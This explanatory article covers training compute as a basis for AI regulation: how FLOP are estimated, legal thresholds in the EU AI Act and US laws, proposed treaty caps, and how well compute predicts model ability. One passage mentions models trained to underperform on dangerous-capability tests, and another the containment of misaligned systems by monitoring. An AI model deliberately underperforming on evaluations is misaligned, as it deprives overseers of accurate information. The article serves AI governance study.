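# Training compute as a measure of AI capability in proposals to cap AI

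## What is training compute, and why would a ceiling on AI be set in it?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to produce an AI model. It is one of the few facts about a model that a developer knows before the model exists, so lawmakers have based rules on it. The EU's AI Act requires extra reporting and testing from developers whose models are trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a similar threshold at 10^26. Stricter proposals would ban training runs above a set number of operations, to keep AI from becoming more capable than people can safely handle.

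### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication or one addition, on numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP here means a total number of operations, whereas chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second, executes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate one chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so developers run thousands of chips side by side.

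Training uses those operations to adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it does. In pre-training, the first stage and usually the largest, developers feed the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and their software adjusts the parameters so that the model gets a little better each time at predicting the next token. The resulting model can continue any text but is a poor assistant. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring rule or a second model grades its attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. All training after pre-training is called post-training. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pre-training compute,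 and up to 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model.

Nobody tallies the operations one by one. Developers estimate the total, either from the design of the model or from the use of the hardware, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) work through both methods. The estimate from the design is

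C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the work that each parameter causes for each token. One multiplication and one addition make two operations on the forward pass, when the model computes its prediction. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much again, so the total is three times the forward pass; Sevilla, Heim and colleagues write the factor as 2 × 3. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, the sum is 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

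The estimate from the hardware is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation, meaning the share of that peak which the chips really achieve. One of the Commission's examples took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which is 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50%, the product is a little over 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

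Utilisation is the weakest part of the estimate. Chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other, and Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. Using 30% instead of 50% in the example lowers the total by 40%, to about 4 × 10^23. The Commission wants estimates accurate to within 30%. A developer can get its utilisation from its own logs, but an outsider has to guess, and that guess alone can put the estimate off by more than 30%.

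The shortcut 6 × P × D also assumes a dense model, in which every parameter is used for every token. Many large models are instead mixtures of experts, in which a small routing component sends each token through only a few of many parallel blocks, called experts. For these models, P has to be the number of active parameters, meaning those used for a given token. Training a hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters, 25 billion of them active, on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count would give 3 × 10^25, which is twenty times too high and would wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold. The Commission offers the shortcut only for dense models. Its general rule, which multiplies the number of passes through the network by the operations per pass, leads to using the active count.

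Chips can also calculate with shorter, less precise numbers, and an H100 performs roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The design estimate stays the same because the number of operations doesn't change, but in the hardware estimate, H must be the peak speed for the format in use, or the result will be off by a factor of two. Rule writers must also decide whether a low-precision operation counts as a whole one. The Commission counts all operations equally. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would count either the raw total or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so developers could not fit more operations under the cap by switching to shorter numbers.

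### Why limit an input

The case for a ceiling starts from alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want them to. Nobody can show that any alignment method will work on a system far more capable than its makers. Some researchers therefore propose letting AI reach roughly the level of human experts, then holding it there and using the time to work on alignment.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July 2026, describes such a pause in detail. The United States and China agree on a shared ceiling, raise it together through the early 2030s and stop in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human minds. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a post by a contributor to the scenario, explains why they would stop there. AI systems at that level would be similar enough to today's that current alignment methods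 might more or less work. If those methods failed, guarded data centres and constant monitoring could still contain the systems, but could not contain a superintelligence. The AIs would then do alignment research for about ten years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, says in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

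The wait is meant to be temporary, though, because arms-control deals break down, some chips will escape any inspection (the plan assumes about 1.5%), and improving technology makes forbidden training cheaper every year. A ceiling of this kind has to hold for at least a decade, and its advocates doubt it could hold for many decades.

Other proposals would set the limit much lower. The MIRI draft sets it below the training compute of today's leading models, which people could go on using. The draft does not treat those models as dangerous in the relevant sense. The lower limit provides a margin, because nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take.

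A ceiling on AI ability could be enforced directly by testing models and stopping at the ones that score too high. But MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that ability becomes known only after training, when a dangerous system already exists and may be impossible to contain. Companies might also train a model to do badly on the tests that matter, although the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* predicts that auditors could usually detect this.

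Training compute can be estimated before a large run begins, because a developer has to reserve chips, power and money in advance and has its own commercial reasons to get the estimate right. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the price of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million and 10^26 at about $70 million, assuming a favourable rental price and counting only the main run. Outsiders can check the figure too, since a cloud provider knows how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. Compute is also hard to cheat on. A developer can lower a model's benchmark score while keeping the ability, but if methods stay the same, using less compute produces a weaker model. Finally, compute combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one figure, so a regulator needs only one threshold.

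The hardware matters most for a treaty between states that do not trust each other, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips made in a few factories. Scher and colleagues would allow unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100s. By MIRI's calculation, such a cluster would need 730 days to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, which might give somebody time to notice. That figure is consistent with 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed; in 16-bit arithmetic, the run would take about four years.

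Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* that limiting the capabilities of unpredictable software all over the world looks virtually impossible, while compute is "much, much easier to control". He grants that a hard cap might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a treaty based on this idea, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) develops the idea as a "Compute Pause Button".

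Many people who want to slow AI down do not propose a ceiling on training compute. *AI 2040* sets its ceiling at a level of capability. For regulation inside the United States, the AI Futures Project would rather control how companies allocate their compute, for instance by requiring them to use 70% of it to serve outside customers, and then adjust the shares as capability test results come in. It says these measures, too, are imperfect proxies for risk. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a freeze at the current frontier, a cap at some dangerous capability, a limit on chip holdings and a limit on compute per run, and finds all of them suboptimal.

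### Triggers and caps

Regulators can use a training compute threshold as a trigger or a cap. A developer that crosses a trigger takes on duties, such as notifying the government, testing the model or guarding it against theft, while training above a cap is illegal. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, makes the same distinction using the terms "regulated" and "strict". Four of the eight proposals give figures, and three of those four combine a cap with a lower trigger.

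Heim and Koessler defend compute only as a trigger for further scrutiny, which they call an initial filter. Regulators would use this cheap measurement to set aside the great majority of models, then examine the rest with slower and better tools, and the results would decide what precautions the developer must take. Heim and Koessler compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, in which officials first check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds some level and begin a thorough study only if it does.

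When a compute threshold only triggers regulatory duties, missing a dangerous model does some harm, but usually harm that can be remedied. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, its developer skips evaluations it should have run, and the regulator learns of the danger late, perhaps after people have been harmed. The Commission can still designate the model as a systemic risk on grounds other than compute, and civil and criminal liability apply to models of any size. The opposite mistake does even less harm. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold pays for some tests and paperwork, and can contest the classification under the AI Act.

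If a dangerous model can be trained with less compute than the cap allows, anyone may lawfully build it, and once someone does, the cap has failed at its only purpose. Scher and colleagues write that a superintelligence breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once", and they consider a single case as serious as a mass thermonuclear exchange. Their draft therefore also restricts training below the cap. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval and may use only methods on an approved list.

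A cap can also mistakenly forbid a harmless model, and this error is hard to discover because nobody can test a model that nobody was allowed to train. MIRI accepts that a low limit would forgo a great deal of value but still recommends one, reasoning that a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead should brake.

### Where the number can mislead

Training compute is only a rough measure of a model's ability. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of loose correlations in which more compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error with more ability, and more ability with more risk. A model with better data or a better method can outperform one that took more computation to train.

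The relation between training compute and capability also changes over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP a year from now will probably do more than one trained with 10^24 FLOP today. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into such methods as well as training runs, because they expect that capabilities could otherwise keep rising under the cap.

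There is also no standard for what to count as training compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) records a disagreement over whether to include only pre-training or also post-training and the compute a model uses once in service. Heim and Koessler would include only pre-training. The AI Act's recitals add fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material that a model has written. When a developer trains a model to imitate a "parent" model, the Commission leaves out the compute used to train the parent. Under the common convention that Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes, the total covers only the final version of a system, not the experiments that led up to it.

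## Which compute limits exist, and how were their numbers chosen?

The compute limits that governments have written into law all trigger obligations for developers rather than cap training. Caps exist only in draft treaties and policy proposals, where they range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. They differ by up to a factor of a thousand because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would require. Lawmakers had an easier task because they wanted to single out the most advanced models of the day and knew roughly how much compute those had used.

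### Triggers in law

The EU's AI Act sorts models into two tiers. The first is general-purpose AI models, which can perform many distinct tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The second is general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk" because their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities.

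The presumption starts a procedure set out in European Commission guidance. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. The developer can argue in the notice that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it tells the developer so. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The duties are to evaluate the model (including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour), to assess and reduce the risks, to report serious incidents, and to secure the model and its hardware. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, unless the model has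 systemic-risk status.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact equal those of the most advanced models. The Commission's April 2026 guidance describes this power but names no model designated under it, and still puts the threshold at 10^25. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

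The choice of 10^25 follows fairly directly from the definition. Systemic risk depends on a comparison with the most advanced models, so the threshold had to be close to the frontier. When the Council and Parliament reached agreement in December 2023, few models apart from OpenAI's GPT-4 had plausibly passed it. The number marks where the frontier was then, and nobody derived it from a measurement of danger. Under the Act, the Commission is to adjust it as the technology develops. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend using such thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They advise against tracking a fixed level of ability, because doing so gets harder as methods improve.

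The EU's second threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. It comes from the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose the figure as typical of models with one billion parameters trained on large datasets. By the shortcut 6 × P × D, a model of that size would need a very large dataset, about 17 trillion tokens, to reach 10^23 FLOP. A model above the threshold may still be too narrow to count, and one below it may be general enough. The duties in this tier are light, mainly technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

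In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, set its main reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's number. Companies training a model above that threshold had to tell the federal government about the training, their protections against theft and their safety test results. The order counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so developers could not avoid the threshold by switching number formats. It also set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. These models tend to be far smaller than language models, and nearly all of them would have fallen below the main threshold.

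The order gave no reasons for either figure and treated both as placeholders until the Commerce Department wrote proper definitions. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the department had finished. No publicly known model had reached the main threshold of 10^26 when Biden signed the order, so it would have applied to the next generation of models but not to existing ones. That explains the threshold's general level, but the choice of 10^26 over, say, 5 × 10^25 is harder to explain, except by lawmakers' preference for round numbers.

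The figure remained in use after the order ended because California adopted it. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses 10^26. Developers who exceed that threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model when they deploy it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. From 2027, a state agency will recommend each year whether to update the definitions. New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold. Governor Kathy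 Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it close to California's law.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al., 2024) says that laws have to identify which models pose the greatest dangers and so warrant regulatory attention. All of these triggers serve that purpose, and none depends on models becoming dangerous at 10^25 or 10^26, or on models below those thresholds being safe.

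### Caps in proposals

A cap does depend on a claim of that kind. Its authors have to believe that whatever people can build underneath it is tolerable.

The oldest of the drafts, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, dates from November 2023. It bans AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulates those above 10^21, with requirements such as outside audits and information security. The ban covers possession and use, with no exception for existing models, so countries that joined would almost certainly have had to switch off GPT-4. The draft does not show how its numbers were derived. It calls them imperfect proxies and requires yearly conferences in Geneva to review them, because dangerous systems are expected to need less compute as methods improve. It also prohibits human-level AI, regardless of how much compute went into it.

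Scher and colleagues chose the same limit of 10^24 FLOP two years later for MIRI's draft agreement. MIRI assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in late 2025 would be roughly as capable as one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP in late 2023, so the later draft permits considerably more capable models under the same limit.

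MIRI's agreement divides training runs into three bands by compute. Anyone may carry out a run below 10^22 FLOP without approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must declare the run in advance and open all of its code and training data to inspection. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, and either side can demand changes. During training, the agreement's technical body can ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model, and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. The agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

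The definition of a training run covers pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and any large search for good training settings that updates a model's parameters. Anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build a superintelligence, so the other parties don't have to prove intent.

The draft has a separate rule for existing models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Developers have released the weights (trained parameters) of many of them for anyone to download, and no treaty can recall those copies. The draft therefore lets people keep using any model made before the agreement, but bars them from training it further with more than 10^23 FLOP. According to the draft, it is feasible to prevent large modifications, but not use. Fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of pre-training compute, so 10^23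 FLOP would cover routine fine-tuning of a 10^25 FLOP model, but not a reinforcement learning run that used a large share of the original compute.

This exemption depends on a model's release date, so the timing of the agreement matters a great deal. If states signed in 2028, every model released by then would remain legal to use, regardless of its capability or training compute. The exemption is safe only if the leading models are still harmless when the agreement takes effect.

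The numbers can also be changed. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body can change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto. The technical body can also authorise exceptions for activities such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, which may then exceed 10^24 under supervision.

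Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* puts the cap a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, with mandatory reporting from 10^25. He explains the number only in a footnote, where he writes that 10^27 was more than anyone had yet used to train a system, and that a better understanding of how ability grows with compute might justify a higher or lower figure. The cap would therefore not have ruled out any system that existed when he wrote.

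Aguirre's cap applies to all the compute behind a model's output, including the training of any larger model that the developer used as a teacher. A second limit restricts how fast an AI system may run to 10^20 FLOP per second, about the combined peak 16-bit speed of 100,000 H100 chips. Aguirre expects the two limits together to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He doesn't expect them to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A compute limit would have to be quite low to prevent AGI, so he relies instead on strict legal liability and a licensing system in which developers must show that a powerful model is safe.

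The campaign group ControlAI proposes a system that falls between triggers and caps. Its plan *A Narrow Path* aims to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Its policy brief for governments, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would require a licence for any training run above 10^25 FLOP. Applicants would have to submit plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting a system down. Data centres and cloud providers would need a separate licence above 10^17 FLOP per second, which is only about 100 H100s. Licensing is stricter than the EU's rules because developers must get permission before training, and the regulator can refuse. But it sets no upper limit on compute. The brief tries to prevent superintelligence by directly banning certain abilities, including surpassing human intelligence in general tasks and improving other AI systems. These bans would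 also apply below the compute threshold.

The table lists the main limits that come with a number.

| Source of the limit | Number (FLOP) | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Presumes systemic risk; brings notification, testing, incident reporting and security duties; developer may contest | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU guidelines | 10^23 | Indicates that a model is general-purpose; brings documentation and copyright duties | In use, not legally binding |
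| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological sequence models | Required reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Requires published reports and incident reporting; more for companies with revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Requires safety disclosures and incident reporting | Signed; applies from January 2027 |
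| Scher and colleagues | 10^24; 10^23 for post-training; 10^22 | Forbids training above 10^24 and post-training above 10^23; requires approval and monitoring from 10^22 | Proposal |
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | 10^24; 10^21 | Forbids systems above 10^24; regulates them from 10^21 | Proposal |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27; 10^25 | Forbids more than 10^27 behind any output; requires reporting from 10^25 | Proposal |
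| ControlAI | 10^25 | Requires a licence before training | Proposal |

### How MIRI arrived at 10^24

MIRI has explained its choice of cap at more length than anyone else who has proposed one. It wants to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk. An ideal cap would be just below the amount of compute that produces a superintelligence, or an AI able to do AI research on its own. MIRI writes that "nobody knows" how high is too high.

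Scaling laws are curves fitted to past training runs that relate pre-training compute to a model's prediction error. Companies use them to forecast how a large model will perform from experiments on small ones. MIRI sees two obstacles to using them to choose a compute limit. First, prediction error means little until someone relates it to abilities that matter in the world, and benchmarks are a notoriously unreliable way to do that. Second, the curves assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same, while both are improving quickly. MIRI thinks solid forecasts might become possible if a halt actually froze both. Those forecasts would help with revising the limit later, but the first limit has to be chosen another way.

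MIRI based its cap on models that already existed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10^24, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. MIRI did not consider even the leading models of the time dangerous in the relevant sense, so a new model trained with the same methods and slightly less compute should not be dangerous either. Such a run would cost around a million dollars, which gives some idea of how tight the cap is.

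MIRI set its cap of 10^24 below the frontier to allow for progress in what a given amount of compute can achieve. It imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after publication. At a threefold improvement per year, a 10^24 run would by then achieve what took 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 when MIRI wrote, so the best newly trained models would resemble the DeepSeek models or somewhat exceed them. But MIRI also suspects that the recent trend is much faster than threefold. If the improvement were tenfold per year, a run at the cap would after two years match a 10^26 run from the time of writing, which would leave only a thin margin.

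MIRI acknowledges that its limits rest on two uncertain assumptions. The first is that nobody can train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the algorithms and data available before the agreement. The second is that illegal research after the agreement won't make it possible with less than 10^22 FLOP, where training is unmonitored. The second assumption depends on the research ban holding. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, and models trained with that much compute have so far been harmless. But if somebody secretly found a much better method, a run below that threshold would need no approval, and inspectors would have no reason to look at it.

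MIRI also considered that a higher cap would be easier to monitor, because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is far more conspicuous than a run of 10^24 on 1,000. It gave this little weight, although it concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find clusters as small as 16 H100s. MIRI saw two reasons to keep the cap low. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and there were anecdotal reports of AI speeding up research inside those companies. If AI that can do such research spread widely, the agreement's ban on research would be harder to verify.

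This reasoning supports a limit in the general region of 10^24, somewhat below the training compute of 2025's near-frontier models. It would support 3 × 10^23 or 3 × 10^24 about equally well, and MIRI says it isn't tied to the specific thresholds.

That region lies below every trigger aimed at frontier models because the limits serve different purposes. The EU's legislators wanted to catch the few most advanced models and spare everyone else the cost, so they set their threshold near the top. MIRI needs every model below its limit to be harmless, including models trained a few years later with better methods. A training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore below the threshold for the EU's presumption of systemic risk but would be illegal under MIRI's agreement.

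Compute thresholds and caps should diverge over time. A threshold meant to identify the 10 or 20 leading models has to rise as companies spend more on training, whereas a cap meant to hold ability at a fixed level has to fall as methods improve, unless a ban on research stops the improvement.

Scher and colleagues point out that states have previously agreed to limits below their existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and under the START treaty of 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, each phased out more than 4,000 warheads. MIRI's cap would also be below the level of existing models, but models whose weights are public would stay in circulation, whereas navies could break up their ships under observation. The most capable AI in lawful use would therefore be whatever companies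 had released before the agreement began.

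## How well does training compute predict what a model can do?

Training compute predicts a language model's error at guessing the next token very well, its average score over many tests fairly well, and its score on any single test poorly. Comparing old models with new ones exaggerates the relationship, because developers have spent more on compute and improved their methods at the same time. It is fair to compare models of about the same date. Among those, compute distinguishes the leading group from the rest, but it poorly predicts the ranking of models whose compute differs by less than a factor of ten.

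### From compute to prediction error

At every position in a text, a language model gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next, so lower is better. The best-known scaling law for this loss comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), took more precise constants from the paper's source files:

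L = 1.6934 + 406.4 / P^0.3392 + 410.7 / D^0.2849

where L is the loss and P and D are, as before, the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The first number is a floor, the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since nobody can foresee every word. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grows.

For a training run of 10^24 FLOP with 20 tokens per parameter, which was close to the best ratio in those experiments, the formula predicts a loss of about 1.90. For a larger model trained with ten times the compute, it predicts about 1.84. The average uncertainty about the next token is then equivalent to an even choice among 6.7 tokens for the smaller model and 6.3 for the larger one.

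Laws of this form fit well. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the small runs to predict the loss of models that took 300 times as much compute, and were off by 0.7%. Because loss changes so little with compute, an error of that size at 10^24 FLOP amounts to misjudging the compute by a factor of about 1.5. *Skaling* (2026) compared several laws on several collections of training runs and found that the Hoffmann form explains at least 95% of the variation in loss. On one collection, that form's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it.

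The constants are also too uncertain to justify four decimal places. When *Chinchilla Scaling* refitted the law to 240 data points, the floor came out at 1.82 instead of 1.69. That difference is twice the reduction in loss from the tenfold increase in compute in the example above. It hardly matters for models similar to those in the original runs, because the other constants shift to compensate, but it matters a great deal when extrapolating to models far larger than those in the data.

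Even at this first step, compute alone is not enough for a prediction, because developers can divide it badly between parameters and data. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. With about the same compute, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Under their scaling law, the losses would be about 1.97 for Gopher and 1.92 for Chinchilla, and a run with a good split could have matched Gopher's loss with a third of its compute. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven points above Gopher according to *EfficientLLM* (2025).

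### From prediction error to test scores

Loss is a poor guide to how much a model can help its users or harm other people. Researchers usually measure ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Training compute predicts scores on these much less reliably than it predicts loss.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that the way multiple-choice benchmarks are scored is one reason compute is a weaker predictor of performance on them. They tracked the probability that models from five families gave to the right answer through each stage of scoring on twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of that probability initially had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% once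 they rescaled the probability against the wrong answers on offer, and fell again when they converted the result into right or wrong.

A scaling law for loss predicts the probability a model gives to the right answer, but whether the model answers correctly also depends on the probabilities it gives to wrong answers, which makes its accuracy harder to predict. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 4% and the most likely wrong answer 3%, while a larger model gives them 10% and 12%. The larger model gets the question wrong even though it gives the right answer a much higher probability than the small model does.

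Averaging over many tasks removes much of this noise. Gadre and colleagues predicted their largest model's average error rate over 17 tasks to within 0.05% to 2.9%, depending on the training data. For single tasks, the same method missed by 2% to 82%. Predictions of the average were also sensitive to which small models were included in the fit. Leaving out the small model trained with the most compute raised one prediction's error from 0.05% to more than 10%.

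Gadre and colleagues chose those 17 easier tasks from a list of 46 because a small model already did clearly better than chance on them. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18, or 39%. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend or fell as models got better at prediction. Some of these patterns depended on the experimental set-up. For example, scores on the CommonsenseQA question set showed no steady trend in one group's experiments but a clean one in another's, which used a different number of answer choices.

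Training data matters even more. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, even if their design and size differ. Companies find scaling laws so useful because each uses the same data throughout a series of experiments. But a legal cap on compute has to apply to all companies, and their data differ and are mostly secret.

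### Scores against compute across developers

A regulator doesn't need the intermediate steps if training compute predicts benchmark scores directly. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested this on 38 models and six benchmarks in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They fitted an S-shaped curve to older models, used it to predict the scores of newer ones, and repeated this as the data grew. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.102 (about ten percentage points) for predictions from training compute, 0.146 for predictions from release date alone, and 0.068 for predictions from a model's results on other benchmarks.

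Ten points is a respectable result, but it slightly overstates how well a legal threshold would predict ability, because Pimpale and colleagues didn't use the raw operation count. Many developers train small models for longer than the scaling law recommends, because small models are cheaper to run, and so get less ability per operation. Following a method that Owen introduced in 2024, Pimpale and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss. Legal thresholds count every operation actually used. For the leading models, compute also predicted ability hardly better than release date did, with direct forecasts off by 0.119 and 0.125 respectively.

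*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) comes closest to a test with the release date held fixed. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and uses their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Its regression predicts each model's score from its training compute, its developer and which of three periods it was released in.

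Training compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores, and for 45% among major developers alone. Ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. Compute, date and developer together left nearly half of the variation in scores unexplained.

Even after allowing for developer and period, models from the major developers differ widely in how efficiently they use training compute. A model at the 10th percentile of efficiency needs 41 times as much compute as one at the 90th to reach the same capability. At that ratio, an efficient model trained with 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP would match an inefficient one trained with 10^25. If the spread follows a bell curve, a model has about a one-in-eight chance of outperforming another from the same developer and period that was trained with ten times as much compute.

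Some of that spread comes from how compute was recorded. Most of the 809 models are fine-tuned variants of about 200 base models, and Mertens and colleagues often had to assign a variant the compute of its base model, so differences in fine-tuning appear as differences in efficiency. The spread is still relevant to a regulator who counts only pre-training compute, because that regulator would face the same problem, but it probably overstates how much pre-training runs differ in efficiency.

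Developers also differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) had already found such differences between model families, using about 100 public models. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft 60 times as efficiently.

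At the frontier, compute looks far more important. Training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold from Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. Mertens and colleagues find that this increase alone could account for the entire gain in score. Their compute figure for GPT-4.5 is a rough estimate from an outside website, but compute remained the main driver when they dropped all such estimates.

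The two findings are consistent. When compute varies by a factor of 5,000, it outweighs everything else, but when two models' compute differs by a factor of three, the quality of the data or the fine-tuning can easily determine which performs better. Additional compute also raised scores less among the larger models. Ten times the compute would raise a score from 50% to 61% among the larger half of the major developers' models, and from 50% to 75% among the smaller half.

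This is fairly good news for a trigger aimed at the 10 or 20 most advanced models. In an essay written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI expects new abilities to keep appearing first among the models trained with the most compute. A cap, however, has to limit the best model that anyone can build with the permitted compute, rather than the average one.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of pre-training compute, which is close to the best that models achieve. The estimates are based on about 7,000 versions of models released between 2022 and 2026. At 10^24 FLOP, the level of MIRI's proposed cap, that score was 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, and 83% on a test of following instructions.

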